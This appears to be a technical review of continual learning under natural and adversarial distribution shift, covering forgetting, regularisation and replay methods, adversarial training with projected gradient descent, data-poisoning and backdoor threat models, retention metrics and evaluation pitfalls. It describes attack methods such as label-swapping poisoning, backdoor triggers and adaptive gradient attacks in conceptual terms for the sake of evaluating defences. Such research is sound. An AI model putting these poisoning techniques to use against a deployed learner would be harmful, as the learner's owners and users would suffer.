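# Continual Learning Under Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shift

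## Continual learning and the two kinds of shift

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. In most machine learning, engineers instead collect all the data, shuffle them and train once. If the data later change, the model's owner can retrain it from scratch on all the old and new data, or continue training the existing model on the new data alone. Retraining from scratch is expensive, but van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that practitioners tend to do it anyway. Training on the new data alone is cheaper, but neural networks cope badly with it, and continual learning researchers are trying to make it work.

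A natural shift is a change in the data that is not intended to harm the learner, such as new classes, bad weather, a worn sensor or a software update. An adversarial shift is a change that an opponent makes to harm the learner, either in the training data or in the inputs that the trained model has to classify. Research on neural network security and research on continual learning were largely separate until recently, as Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) observe in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, so a typical result concerns only one kind of shift.

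### The task stream and its three settings

The learner receives a stream of datasets D₁, D₂, …, D_T, one per task. Each Dₜ is a set of pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, and each task has its own underlying distribution. At step t the learner starts from the weights wₜ₋₁, trains on Dₜ and ends with new weights wₜ. It then loses access to Dₜ, except for whatever the rules allow it to store. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) states the goal as low excess risk, which is the expected loss summed over all T tasks minus the lowest sum that any single set of weights could reach.

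A stream can be hard for different reasons, depending on what information the learner has at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings on that basis. Its running example is Split MNIST, which divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each.

- **Task-incremental learning.** Each test input comes with the identity of its task, so the learner only has to choose between, say, 0 and 1. A person who learns the piano and then the violin is in this position, since it is always clear which instrument is on the table.
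- **Domain-incremental learning.** The question stays the same, the inputs change, and nothing identifies the task. Learning to drive in one kind of weather after another is the standard example. On Split MNIST the question becomes whether a digit is even or odd.
- **Class-incremental learning.** The set of possible answers grows. A model that learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses, must afterwards tell a cat from a cow, although it never trained on the two together.

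In real streams, tasks can blend into one another or come back, and several things can change at once. Researchers call a stream without sharp boundaries between tasks "task-free", and any of the three settings can occur in such a stream.

### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Gradient descent on D₂ moves a network's weights towards low loss on D₂. That loss does not measure performance on D₁, so the weights drift away from values that suited the earlier task. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that this forgetting was severe, and the name "catastrophic forgetting" dates from then. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that it might be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on old knowledge would mostly cancel out. The same network learns both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack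 of capacity.

Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents learning. Stability is the ability to keep old knowledge, plasticity is the ability to acquire new knowledge, and most methods gain one by giving up some of the other. This trade-off is not strict, because a learner can do badly at both. Van de Ven and colleagues point to work from 2023 in which networks that trained on a sequence of tasks lost much of their ability to learn anything further.

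### Four families of methods

Regularisation-based methods add a penalty for moving the weights. Hu and Duan write the general form of the update as

wₜ = argmin over w of { average loss of w on Dₜ + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²_H },

where ‖v‖²_H stands for vᵀHv and the matrix H sets how stiffly each direction resists change. With H at zero this is ordinary training; as H grows without limit the model freezes. The best-known member of the family is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, EWC anchors every weight to its old value with a spring, and the springs differ in stiffness. The penalty is Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢᴬ)², where λ sets the importance of the old task overall and Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum that matrix equals the second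 derivative of the loss, so Fᵢ measures how sharply task A's loss rises when weight i moves. The unequal stiffness matters. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues put the same penalty on every weight, the network kept much of task A and could not learn task B properly.

Replay mixes old examples, either stored or produced by a generative model, into the training on new data, so that the loss again includes a term for earlier tasks. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) describes replay as the most popular family. iCaRL, an influential design by Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), keeps a fixed memory of K images, with K/t for each of the t classes seen so far. It chooses each class's images one at a time by herding, which adds the image that brings the mean of the stored features closest to the mean of the whole class. The most useful images come first, so the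 method can later shorten the list by cutting from the end. Training uses the new data plus the memory, with an extra distillation loss that keeps the network's scores for old classes near their earlier values. To classify an image, iCaRL compares its features with the mean features of each class's stored images and picks the nearest. These means change with the features, so they don't become outdated as an ordinary output layer does.

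An architectural approach gives each task its own parameters. Progressive neural networks freeze the existing network and add a new sub-network, with side connections, for every new task. If the learner is told at test time which task it faces, it can avoid forgetting entirely. Otherwise it has to work out which part to use, which is itself a class-incremental problem. The model also keeps growing, and *REDAR* (2026), a paper on class-incremental learning, calls the approach impractical as the number of tasks rises. This is less of a concern for short sequences. In the challenge behind *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification* (2026), which scored entries over three domains and barred stored recordings, 20 of 21 teams used some architectural method.

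Gradient projection changes the update step and keeps the loss the same. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, use the fact that the gradient of a layer's weights always lies in the span of that layer's inputs. After each task they pass a sample of examples through the network, find the few directions that account for most of each layer's inputs, and store those directions as the columns of a matrix M. On the next task they replace the gradient g with g − gMMᵀ. For an old input x that lies in the span of M, MMᵀx equals x, so the corrected step multiplied by x is zero and the layer's response to x does not change. The method stores no raw data. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) describes its drawbacks: each task leaves a smaller space for the next, performance on old tasks can no longer improve, and the method works poorly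 or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias ran members of all these families on Split MNIST. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five tasks. A-GEM is a relative of gradient projection that uses stored examples to decide which steps to forbid, and the separate networks share out a fixed number of parameters instead of adding more.

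| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| A-GEM, 100 stored images per class | 98.5 | 87.7 | 65.1 |
| Plain replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| iCaRL, 100 stored images per class | – | – | 92.5 |
| Separate network per task | 99.6 | – | – |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

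EWC scores very well in the left column but poorly in the right one, where it gets close to 20%. A network gets that score if it labels the last two digits it learned correctly and the other eight wrongly. This is probably because a penalty can preserve the boundary between 0 and 1, and then the boundary between 2 and 3, but the network never has to compare 1 with 2. Replay lets the network make that comparison, but it still falls short on harder images. On Split CIFAR-100, which divides small colour photographs into ten tasks, plain replay reached 37.6% in the class-incremental setting, against 49.8% for training on everything at once. All these figures are for natural shift, with clean data and no adversary.

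### What changes when nobody is attacking

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. For example, a classifier that learned dogs from pictures on grass may be given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which "dog" is still the correct label. In the second kind of shift, the probability of a label given the input changes, so the rule the model learned becomes wrong. A model that predicts electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity can fail once renewable energy spreads, because the same readings may now go with a different demand.

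New classes can also appear, as when a classifier that knows only cats and dogs is shown a fox. Tamang and colleagues count this as a change in the relation between input and label, but in continual learning it is usually treated separately because the set of possible labels has to grow. The last case is corruption, meaning blur, noise or a faulty reading. Work on images mostly treats it as another change in inputs that a good model should withstand. In the data-stream literature, where models learn from records that arrive without end, *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) treats it as noise that the system should filter out rather than adapt to.

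That literature calls change over time "concept drift" and covers its timing in more detail than continual-learning research does. Drift is sudden when one distribution replaces another at a single moment, as when a sensor breaks. It is gradual when old and new examples alternate for a while and the old ones become rarer. Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages, and recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution. The usual continual-learning benchmarks, such as Split MNIST, divide an image collection by class, and the change in them is always sudden and never recurs. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias acknowledge that such streams dominate the field. What researchers know about forgetting under natural shift therefore largely concerns new classes that arrive abruptly.

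Whether a shift is natural or adversarial depends on who or what caused it, which may not be clear from the data. Guo and colleagues trained a network on one digit at a time, using a method that, like gradient projection, steers updates away from old inputs. They added a faint four-pixel square to the corner of 90% of the training images of the digit 3, a mark that either a slightly defective camera or a saboteur could produce. On clean test images of 3, the network's accuracy was 92.9% right after it learned the digit, compared with 99.5% when it was trained without the squares. After six more digits, its accuracy on 3 was 51.9%, compared with 89.3% without the squares.

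### Three things that papers call adversarial

The word "adversarial" causes much confusion. Korycki and Krawczyk note that authors use "adversarial learning" for both attacks by a malicious party and corruption that comes from the environment. Even excluding environmental corruption, "adversarial" refers to three separate problems.

In the most familiar adversarial setting, the opponent perturbs test inputs after training, when the weights are fixed. It replaces an input x with x + δ, where δ is small, so that the model errs. The perturbed input is called an adversarial example.

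In data poisoning, the opponent alters some of the data in Dₜ before the learner trains on them. This changes the learned weights, so the model can make errors even on unaltered inputs. A backdoor is a special case in which the errors appear only when an input contains a trigger the opponent chose.

The third problem involves no attacker. Theorists ask how much a learner can forget if its tasks come in the worst possible sequence, though every example may be genuine and every label correct. "Adversarial" here means only that they consider the maximum forgetting over sequences instead of the average.

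Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Robustness to every small δ at test time does not prevent a model from learning from mislabelled data. Filtering out poisoned training examples does not make the trained network less vulnerable to perturbed inputs. A worst-case bound on forgetting covers an opponent who can only reorder genuine tasks. It covers an opponent who rewrites labels only if the rewritten tasks still satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which often require that a single set of weights fit all the tasks.

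### Four questions about an attacker

Claims about attacks and defences mean little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the opponent can do. For continual learning, the threat model consists of the answers to four questions.

An attacker may be able to change test inputs, training inputs, labels or the replay memory, usually up to some limit. Hu and Duan cap both the number of tasks that the attacker can poison and the expected squared size of the change to each. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) distinguish full control of a dataset from control of a few data points, and list ways an attacker could gain such control: a malicious employee, a breached database server, or a dishonest contractor who does the training.

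An attacker can interfere at training time or at test time. When tasks arrive in a stream, attacks can also be classified by the task they target, because the attacker can interfere during any task, and poisoning one task can harm performance on another. In some of Kluss and Bunzel's attacks, the harmed task's own data stay clean, and the damage comes from the preceding task.

The attacks differ in how much the attacker must know. Hu and Duan assume a strong opponent who knows the current weights and the current dataset, but not the datasets of past tasks, which neither the attacker nor the learner still has. Kluss and Bunzel's simplest attack swaps labels and needs little more than the data of one task and a label from another. Their gradient-based attacks require the model and its continual-learning method, or a good enough copy that the attacker extracts by querying the model.

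The opponent's goal may be low accuracy everywhere, errors on a single class, or a backdoor. Against a continual learner, the opponent can also choose to attack stability, so that the model forgets, or plasticity, so that it cannot learn what comes next. Kluss and Bunzel believe they were the first to study attacks on plasticity. That may be true for deep continual-learning methods, but Korycki and Krawczyk had already described poisoning that slows or cancels a stream classifier's adaptation to real change.

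### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Against perturbed test inputs the standard defence is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights w with low average loss. Adversarial training looks for weights with low average loss after an opponent has done its worst to every input:

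min_w E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} loss(x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. ε limits how much the attack can change the input. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing tool, the usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. This means each colour value can move by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the input. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the altered image falls outside the allowed region, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. After several such steps, the image becomes a training example with its correct label,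 and an ordinary training step updates the weights to reduce the loss on it. The search then repeats with the new weights.

The case for PGD is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, a defence that withstands one attack can fail against another. *Auto-ART* recounts that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, the reported robustness of most models proved more than ten percentage points too high. Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust models on each of its benchmark tracks were between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered inputs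 than the median ordinarily trained model.

The objective above assumes one fixed distribution. When distributions arrive in sequence, minimising it on Dₜ does not constrain robustness to perturbed inputs from D₁, just as ordinary training on Dₜ does not constrain accuracy on D₁.

### An opponent can respond

A natural shift does not depend on what the learner does. For example, fog does not get thicker because a car's vision system has learned to see through it. A researcher can therefore record a natural shift once and replay it to different learners to compare them fairly.

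An attacker can inspect the learner before attacking. PGD computes its perturbation from the gradients of the model under attack and recomputes it when the weights change. An attacker who poisons the training data can imitate natural drift so that the learner adapts to a false change. Attackers can also target the protection against forgetting. One of Kluss and Bunzel's attacks alters a task's data so that learning the task would require a large change in the weights. Stability mechanisms resist such changes, so the learner fails to learn the new task.

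Some attackers do not adapt to the learner. A learner would struggle to distinguish bad images that someone planted once on a public website from those produced by a bad camera. An attacker who does adapt can always repeat a fixed attack, and will switch only to one that harms the learner more. Accuracy under a fixed attack is therefore at best an upper limit on accuracy against an adaptive attacker with the same powers.

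## Measuring retention under each kind of shift

A researcher can compute nearly every measure of retention from A(k, i, p), the accuracy of checkpoint k on the test data of task i under condition p. Checkpoint k is the model after task k, and the condition may be clean inputs, a specified corruption or a specified attack. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot-control model this way, with seven natural perturbations such as a moved camera or different lighting. The same scheme works for attacks, as long as the evaluator recomputes them for each checkpoint.

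### From accuracies to forgetting

With T tasks, final average accuracy under condition p is

FAA(p) = (1/T) Σᵢ A(T, i, p).

When p is an attack or a corruption, this is the model's robust accuracy against it. Forgetting compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the best accuracy the model ever had on it:

F(p) = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{i<T} [ max_{k<T} A(k, i, p) − A(T, i, p) ].

Backward transfer starts from the accuracy right after the model learned the task, and a loss counts as negative:

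BWT(p) = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{i<T} [ A(T, i, p) − A(i, i, p) ].

Forgetting and backward transfer can differ because forgetting is measured from the highest earlier accuracy on a task, while backward transfer is measured from the accuracy when the model first learns it. If accuracy is 80 when the model learns the task, 85 one task later and 78 at the end, forgetting is 7 and backward transfer is −2. Neither measures plasticity, so a model that learns nothing new can show no forgetting. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) therefore adds intransigence, which is the accuracy of a jointly trained reference model on task k minus A(k, k, clean).

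Ruiz and colleagues use a variant called negative backward transfer, which averages each task's performance loss over all later checkpoints, so a task that collapses immediately counts as worse than one that collapses at the end. Papers do not always use the same formula for measures with the same name. The formula here includes the last task in the average, and because that task's loss is zero by definition, the result with ten tasks is a tenth smaller than an average over the other nine.

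The table follows an invented model's accuracy on task 1, in per cent, as it goes on to learn task 2.

| Condition | After task 1 | After task 2 | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 88 | 2 | 98% |
| Corrupted | 70 | 45 | 25 | 64% |
| Attacked | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Someone who tested only clean inputs would conclude that the model had forgotten almost nothing. The loss under attack could in principle be ordinary forgetting, because images the model already gets wrong also count as errors under attack. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) separates forgetting from increased vulnerability to attack by using an attack success rate that counts only inputs the model classifies correctly when they are clean. In the example, that rate rises from 44% (40 of 90) to 89% (78 of 88). Had it stayed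 at 44%, accuracy under attack would have ended near 49%, so ordinary forgetting explains about one of the 40 percentage points lost. This separation is less exact for corruption, because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

### The floor effect

Forgetting under a condition cannot exceed the best accuracy the model ever had under that condition. Low robust forgetting can therefore mean that the model had almost no robustness to lose.

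Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, trained a replay learner with 200 stored images on Split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two classes each, in the class-incremental setting. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the ordinary learner ended with an average accuracy of 0.27% and forgetting of 12.6 points. With adversarial training, it ended with an accuracy of 17.9% and forgetting of 69.6 points. The ordinary learner forgot less because it had less accuracy to lose. Its best accuracy under attack on the earlier tasks can have averaged only about 13%, whereas the adversarially trained learner must have reached about 70% or more.

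Natural shift produces the same effect. On the hardest of Ruiz and colleagues' four sets of robot tasks, the success rate under perturbation was 0.18 right after learning and later fell by 0.16. On an easier set, it started at 0.52 and fell by 0.40. The smaller drop on the harder set was a larger share of its initial success rate.

The share of accuracy retained corrects for the starting level but becomes unreliable near the floor. If a model classifies three of 1,000 attacked images correctly after task 1 and one after task 2, it has retained only 33%, though the difference is just two images. The floor also differs between conditions. In a two-class task, an attacker can push accuracy to zero, but a model still gets about half the images right when they are unreadable, so a fall from 70% to 50% under corruption may be a complete loss. Papers should therefore report the starting and final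 accuracies with any forgetting score.

The choice of attack can itself create a floor. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial robustness below 10% accuracy. It used PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε, because they left more room for models to differ. But a weaker attack may miss errors that a stronger one would find, so keeping the strong attack and shrinking ε is safer. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) runs AutoAttack at ε values of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At 1/255, a slightly robust model may still be accurate enough for a later drop to be measurable.

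### Measures that compare two learners

Mi and colleagues define three more measures of how adversarial training affects a continual learner. All three are differences in percentage points, despite the word "relative" in their names. The figures below are for the replay learner described above.

- **Clean relative decrease** is the final clean accuracy without adversarial training minus the final clean accuracy with it: 48.8 − 28.2 = 20.6.
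- **Forgetting relative increase** is forgetting on clean data with adversarial training minus forgetting without it: 80.6 − 60.0 = 20.6.
- **Robust relative decrease** starts from the accuracy under attack that adversarial training adds when a model trains on all the data at once, here 50.9 points. It subtracts what the same training adds for the continual learner, 17.6 points, which leaves 33.3.

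The paper's own table averages the class-incremental and task-incremental settings, so its clean relative decrease for this learner is 14.5. None of the three measures tracks how robustness on one task declines as the model learns later tasks, because forgetting relative increase uses clean data and robust relative decrease uses only the final model. The measures also have a floor effect. Plain sequential training gets the best clean relative decrease (0.9) and forgetting relative increase (−3.7) of all the continual learners in the table because it already forgets nearly everything without adversarial training.

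Data poisoning needs a different comparison, because it changes the model itself. The researcher trains one copy of the learner on the clean stream and another on the poisoned stream. Korycki and Krawczyk designed Relative Loss of Robustness for this purpose, to evaluate drift detectors, the programs that signal when a stream has changed. If M₀ is performance on the clean stream and M_l is performance at poisoning level l, then

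RLR_l = (M₀ − M_l) / M₀.

The experiments test each detector at five levels of attack to find the level at which it fails. One type of attack flips the labels of 5% to 25% of the records, and the other inserts 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 records each. A weighted sum then combines the results from the five levels.

The published scores do not fit this definition. A higher loss should be worse, but the tables treat higher scores as better. The combined formula also divides by the number of levels even though the weights already add up to one, so with five levels the score cannot exceed 0.2, yet the tables contain values up to 0.95. The scores may be shares of performance retained, but readers cannot confirm that from the formula, so the accuracy curves are safer evidence.

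For backdoors, researchers usually report accuracy on clean inputs and an attack success rate. Here the success rate means the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, which differs from Kim and Lee's use of the term. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) measures both only after the last task, so its results would not show a backdoor that worked for several tasks and then faded.

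### Streams for natural shift

The most direct source of natural shift is data kept in the order it arrived. Korycki and Krawczyk use six real streams, including 2.3 million readings from laboratory sensors and 7.1 million records of network traffic from a botnet study. The classifier has to recognise the attacks in the botnet data, but they are not aimed at the classifier itself. Korycki and Krawczyk score the learner prequentially, meaning that it predicts each record before training on it, and its score is its accuracy over a window of 1,000 records. This works without task boundaries, but it measures only how well the learner handles current data, so it can't detect forgetting unless an old distribution comes back. Because the real streams drift at times that aren't exactly known, they also use six generated streams with known drift.

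Corrupted image sets give more control. ImageNet-C and its smaller counterparts, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, apply 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities. Some researchers use them only for testing. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (2026) trains iCaRL on a class-incremental stream and tests it after successive tasks under changed contrast, frost and compression, each at severities 1, 3 and 5. These tests measure A(k, i, p) for natural corruptions.

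Other studies corrupt the training data. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) applies a glass distortion to every training image in one task of Split CIFAR-10 to control how similar the tasks are. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) adds noise at three levels, from a 5% noise rate in 20% of the data to a 30% rate in 40%. The noise rate and the share of noisy data rise together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

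In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates itself on unlabelled inputs, and the corruptions form the input stream. The usual stream runs through all 15 at severity 5, in an order that *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) lists from Gaussian noise to JPEG compression. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) warns that methods implicitly exploit this predictable order. The survey adds that real shifts are open-ended and often combine several changes, so scores on these streams do not measure a general ability to adapt.

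The standard stream is also too short to reveal some failures. A model can adapt well for a while and then collapse, so *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses longer streams. One repeats, 20 times, a sequence of four corruptions on which the original model scores below 10%.

Most of these streams contain one type of change. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mixed stream, HS-Incremental, to test whether a monitoring system can tell types of shift apart. The stream has ten tasks and five groups of ten classes, and each group appears in two consecutive tasks. For each group, the learner first sees ordinary photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, then the same classes either as drawings, sculptures and other renditions from ImageNet-R or with corruption such as noise or blur. Renditions and corruption alternate from group to group.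 After the initial task, the stream has four arrivals of new classes, three domain shifts and two corruptions.

Every change is labeled, so Yuan and colleagues can score detection and diagnosis separately. A detection counts if it falls within a set window around the true change. Diagnosis accuracy is the share of detected shifts whose type the system names correctly, so it excludes missed shifts. They also report the learner's average accuracy and negative backward transfer.

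All four "new class" changes are also changes of domain, because the images switch back from renditions or corrupted pictures to ordinary photographs whenever new classes arrive. New classes also arrive at every second task, which a method could exploit. The stream contains no attacks.

### Rules for testing attacks

For attacks on test inputs, the threat model must include the budget ε, the distance measure and the attacker's access. Kim and Lee allow each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of the full range on handwritten digits and up to 8/255 on colour photographs, so their two sets of results are for attackers with very different budgets. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

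White-box attacks are not always stronger in practice, because a defence can make gradients useless without making the model robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a defended network so confident that nearly all its gradients came out as zero, and PGD could not make progress. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any decision, and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

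Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such failures. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, is also a white-box attack, and the last, Square Attack, needs no gradients. They re-tested published models and, in all but two cases, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The gap exceeded ten points for only 13 models, though *Auto-ART* wrongly reports that it did for most of them.

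When an evaluation uses several attacks, an image should count as robust only if all of them fail on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first half of the test images and another on the second half. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but an opponent who can use both reduces it to zero.

For a continual learner, the evaluator must also recompute the attack at every checkpoint. Kim and Lee ran AutoAttack on ER-ACE, a replay method, after the ninth of ten tasks on Split CIFAR-100. Those images fooled the final model on 49% of the inputs it otherwise classified correctly, while freshly computed ones fooled it on 86%. An evaluator who reused the old images would have overestimated the model's robustness. With PGD, the old images fooled the final model on 80% and new ones on 82%. The old AutoAttack images likely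 did worse because AutoAttack stops at the first image that succeeds, which may barely cross the decision boundary, so a small change in the model can make it fail.

Old attacks are still worth testing when the attacker has only an old copy of the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*. They find that existing attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class become much less effective after an update with just 30 classes, and they design perturbations that last longer.

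Recomputing attacks takes a lot of compute. With ten tasks, there are 55 pairs of a checkpoint and a task it has already learned, and each pair must be evaluated for every attack and budget. Final average accuracy requires only ten of these pairs. Some researchers save time by attacking a sample of the test data. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of ordinary trained models, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect large losses but too large to rank similar methods.

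An evaluator designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the defences' creators had already attempted adaptive evaluations. They concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Croce and Hein likewise recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

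A result from Mi and colleagues suggests why attacks should be adapted to continual learners. In the task-incremental setting on Split CIFAR-100, one of their baselines kept 4.9% accuracy under PGD but 12.0% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. AutoAttack may have stopped once the model chose a class from another task. That does not count as an error in this setting, because the model is told the task and chooses only among that task's classes. An adapted attack would search for errors within the task.

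### What spoils a comparison

Task order affects how much a model forgets, and many experiments use only one order. Ruiz and colleagues use a single order and a single random seed for each set of tasks. Their results across seven perturbations show that the loss is not specific to one type, but they do not show what would happen under another task order.

Tuning can leak information from later tasks. For example, choosing the strength of an EWC penalty by final average accuracy uses data from tasks the learner has not yet seen. Researchers should tune settings on the tasks seen so far or on a separate sequence. Korycki and Krawczyk avoid the problem by tuning every detector online. For attacks, the evaluator should also fix ε and the number of attack steps before comparing methods.

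An attack can do much more damage than random noise that moves an input by the same distance, because the attack moves it in the most harmful direction. Matching perturbation sizes therefore doesn't make natural and adversarial shift comparable. In the invented example, the model lost 25 points under corruption and 40 under attack, but this does not show that robustness to attacks fades faster. The attack was already more damaging after task 1, when accuracy was 50% under attack and 70% under corruption. A fairer test would adjust the corruption severity and ε until both conditions gave the same accuracy right after learning, then keep them fixed for later checkpoints.

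No dedicated benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the same continual learner under both natural and adversarial shift. The closest experiment is in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a training method called AdvCL. They train a language model with three billion parameters on six text tasks and test it on standard inputs, the gradient attacks PGD and FGSM, random noise, typos and synonyms. But the paper aims to show that AdvCL works, and each task has only 200 test examples, so one example changes a task's accuracy by half a percentage point. The gradient attacks alter the vectors that represent words, which an attacker who can only type text cannot do directly.

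Other evaluations cover part of the problem. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) measures average accuracy and backward transfer on clean data and under AutoAttack, PGD and FGSM, but its continual-learning tests do not include natural corruptions. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) lists OODRobustBench, which combines attacks with 23 natural shifts, among current robustness benchmarks but does not describe it as a test of continual learning.

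## Forgetting under ordinary and worst-case task sequences

The order of tasks alone can make a model forget. Theorists have studied this effect in linear models, where they can calculate the exact weights after each task. They compare orders chosen to cause forgetting with random orders, and the data are genuine in both cases.

### Two tasks at an angle

The smallest case has two tasks with one example each. The model's prediction is w·x, the dot product of its weights and a feature vector. The feature vectors x₁ and x₂ have length 1 and meet at an angle θ. The labels come from a true solution w* of length 1, so yᵢ = w*·xᵢ and a single set of weights fits both tasks. Training starts at w₀ = 0 and continues on each task until the error is zero. Gradient descent then ends at the nearest weights that fit the task:

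wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (yₜ − wₜ₋₁·xₜ) xₜ.

Let e = w − w* be the remaining error in the weights. Training on a task removes the part of e that lies along that task's feature vector. After task 1, e is perpendicular to x₁ and has length at most 1, so its part along x₂ has length at most sin θ. Training on task 2 removes that part. The correction points along x₂, which overlaps with x₁ by cos θ, so the prediction on task 1 shifts by at most sin θ · cos θ. The loss on task 1 had been zero, and it is now at most

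cos²θ · sin²θ.

This peaks at 1/4 when θ is 45°, so moderately similar tasks interfere most. At 0° the second task requires no correction, and at 90° the correction does not affect the first task. One example that reaches the peak has w* perpendicular to x₁ and θ = 45°. Task 1's label is 0, which the starting weights already predict. Task 2's label is 0.71, so training sets w to 0.71 x₂. The prediction on task 1 is then 0.5 instead of 0, a squared error of 0.25.

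In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) prove the result for tasks with many examples, where a set of angles describes how the inputs of the two tasks overlap. The model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, if and only if every angle is 0° or 90°. Their figures are half of those above because they average the loss over both tasks, and the loss on the second is zero. They note that experiments on neural networks also find little forgetting when two tasks are very similar or very different.

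Repeating the tasks changes which angle is worst. If the learner alternates between the two tasks for k steps in total, the bound on task 1's loss becomes (cos²θ)^(k−1) · sin²θ. After ten steps, the worst angle is about 18°, and the worst loss is about 0.04. Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but that forgetting fades slowly because each round of training barely moves the weights.

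### Many small turns

Evron and colleagues keep the same assumptions for more than two tasks: the model has more weights than any one task needs, one solution w* of length at most 1 fits every task, and training includes no method to prevent forgetting. The weights then never move further from w*, whatever the task order. Even so, Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which each task appears once and the average loss on the tasks seen approaches 1, the highest possible value, with the remaining gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√k for k tasks.

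In the two-task formula, cos²θ is the share of the squared error that survives training on task 2, and sin²θ is the share of the surviving error that affects task 1. A single turn cannot make both large, but many small turns can. Suppose e has length 1 after task 1, and each later task turns it by 0.9° and multiplies its length by cos 0.9°. After 100 turns, e has kept 98.8% of its length but has turned 90° to point along x₁, so the loss on task 1 is about 0.98.

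The most recent tasks in this example still have low losses, so the average loss over all tasks is only about a half. Evron and colleagues raise the average towards 1 by placing most of the tasks close to the first one and nearly at right angles to the last.

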